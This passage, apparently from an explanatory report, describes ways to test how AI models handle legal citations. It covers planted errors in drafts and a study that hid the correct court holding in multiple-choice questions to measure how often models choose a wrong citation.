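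People who know about a test may also check more carefully than usual. A law firm could plant errors in drafts without telling its reviewers which ones, as long as it removed the errors before filing so that they didn't mislead the court.

### Hiding the record from the checker

Researchers can also take a well-documented fact and remove the record that a checker needs. They know the right answer, but the checker has to work like someone whose library lacks that record. Demir did this with 5,314 questions based on American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case and asks which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) the passage cites it for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these".

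When the right holding was not among the options, six generative models chose a wrong one in 38 to 86 per cent of questions. The most cautious model, Jev, assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30 per cent of these questions, so it detected a missing authority about 70 per cent of the time. It also raised false alarms, answering "none" to 26 per cent of the questions that did include the right holding. Both rates are close to those assumed for English and Bengali. The number of wrong citations halved when an answer from the most accurate generative model was accepted only if a second model of Jev's kind agreed.

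The hidden cases were American precedents that publishers had put online, so the models may have read them in training. Demir tested for this and concluded that the models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on it. A ruling that has never left a registry also differs because lawyers and judges elsewhere have had no chance to cite or discuss it. To extend the test to such rulings, researchers could scan a set from one registry, keep the scans offline, and ask models about them before anyone publishes the text.
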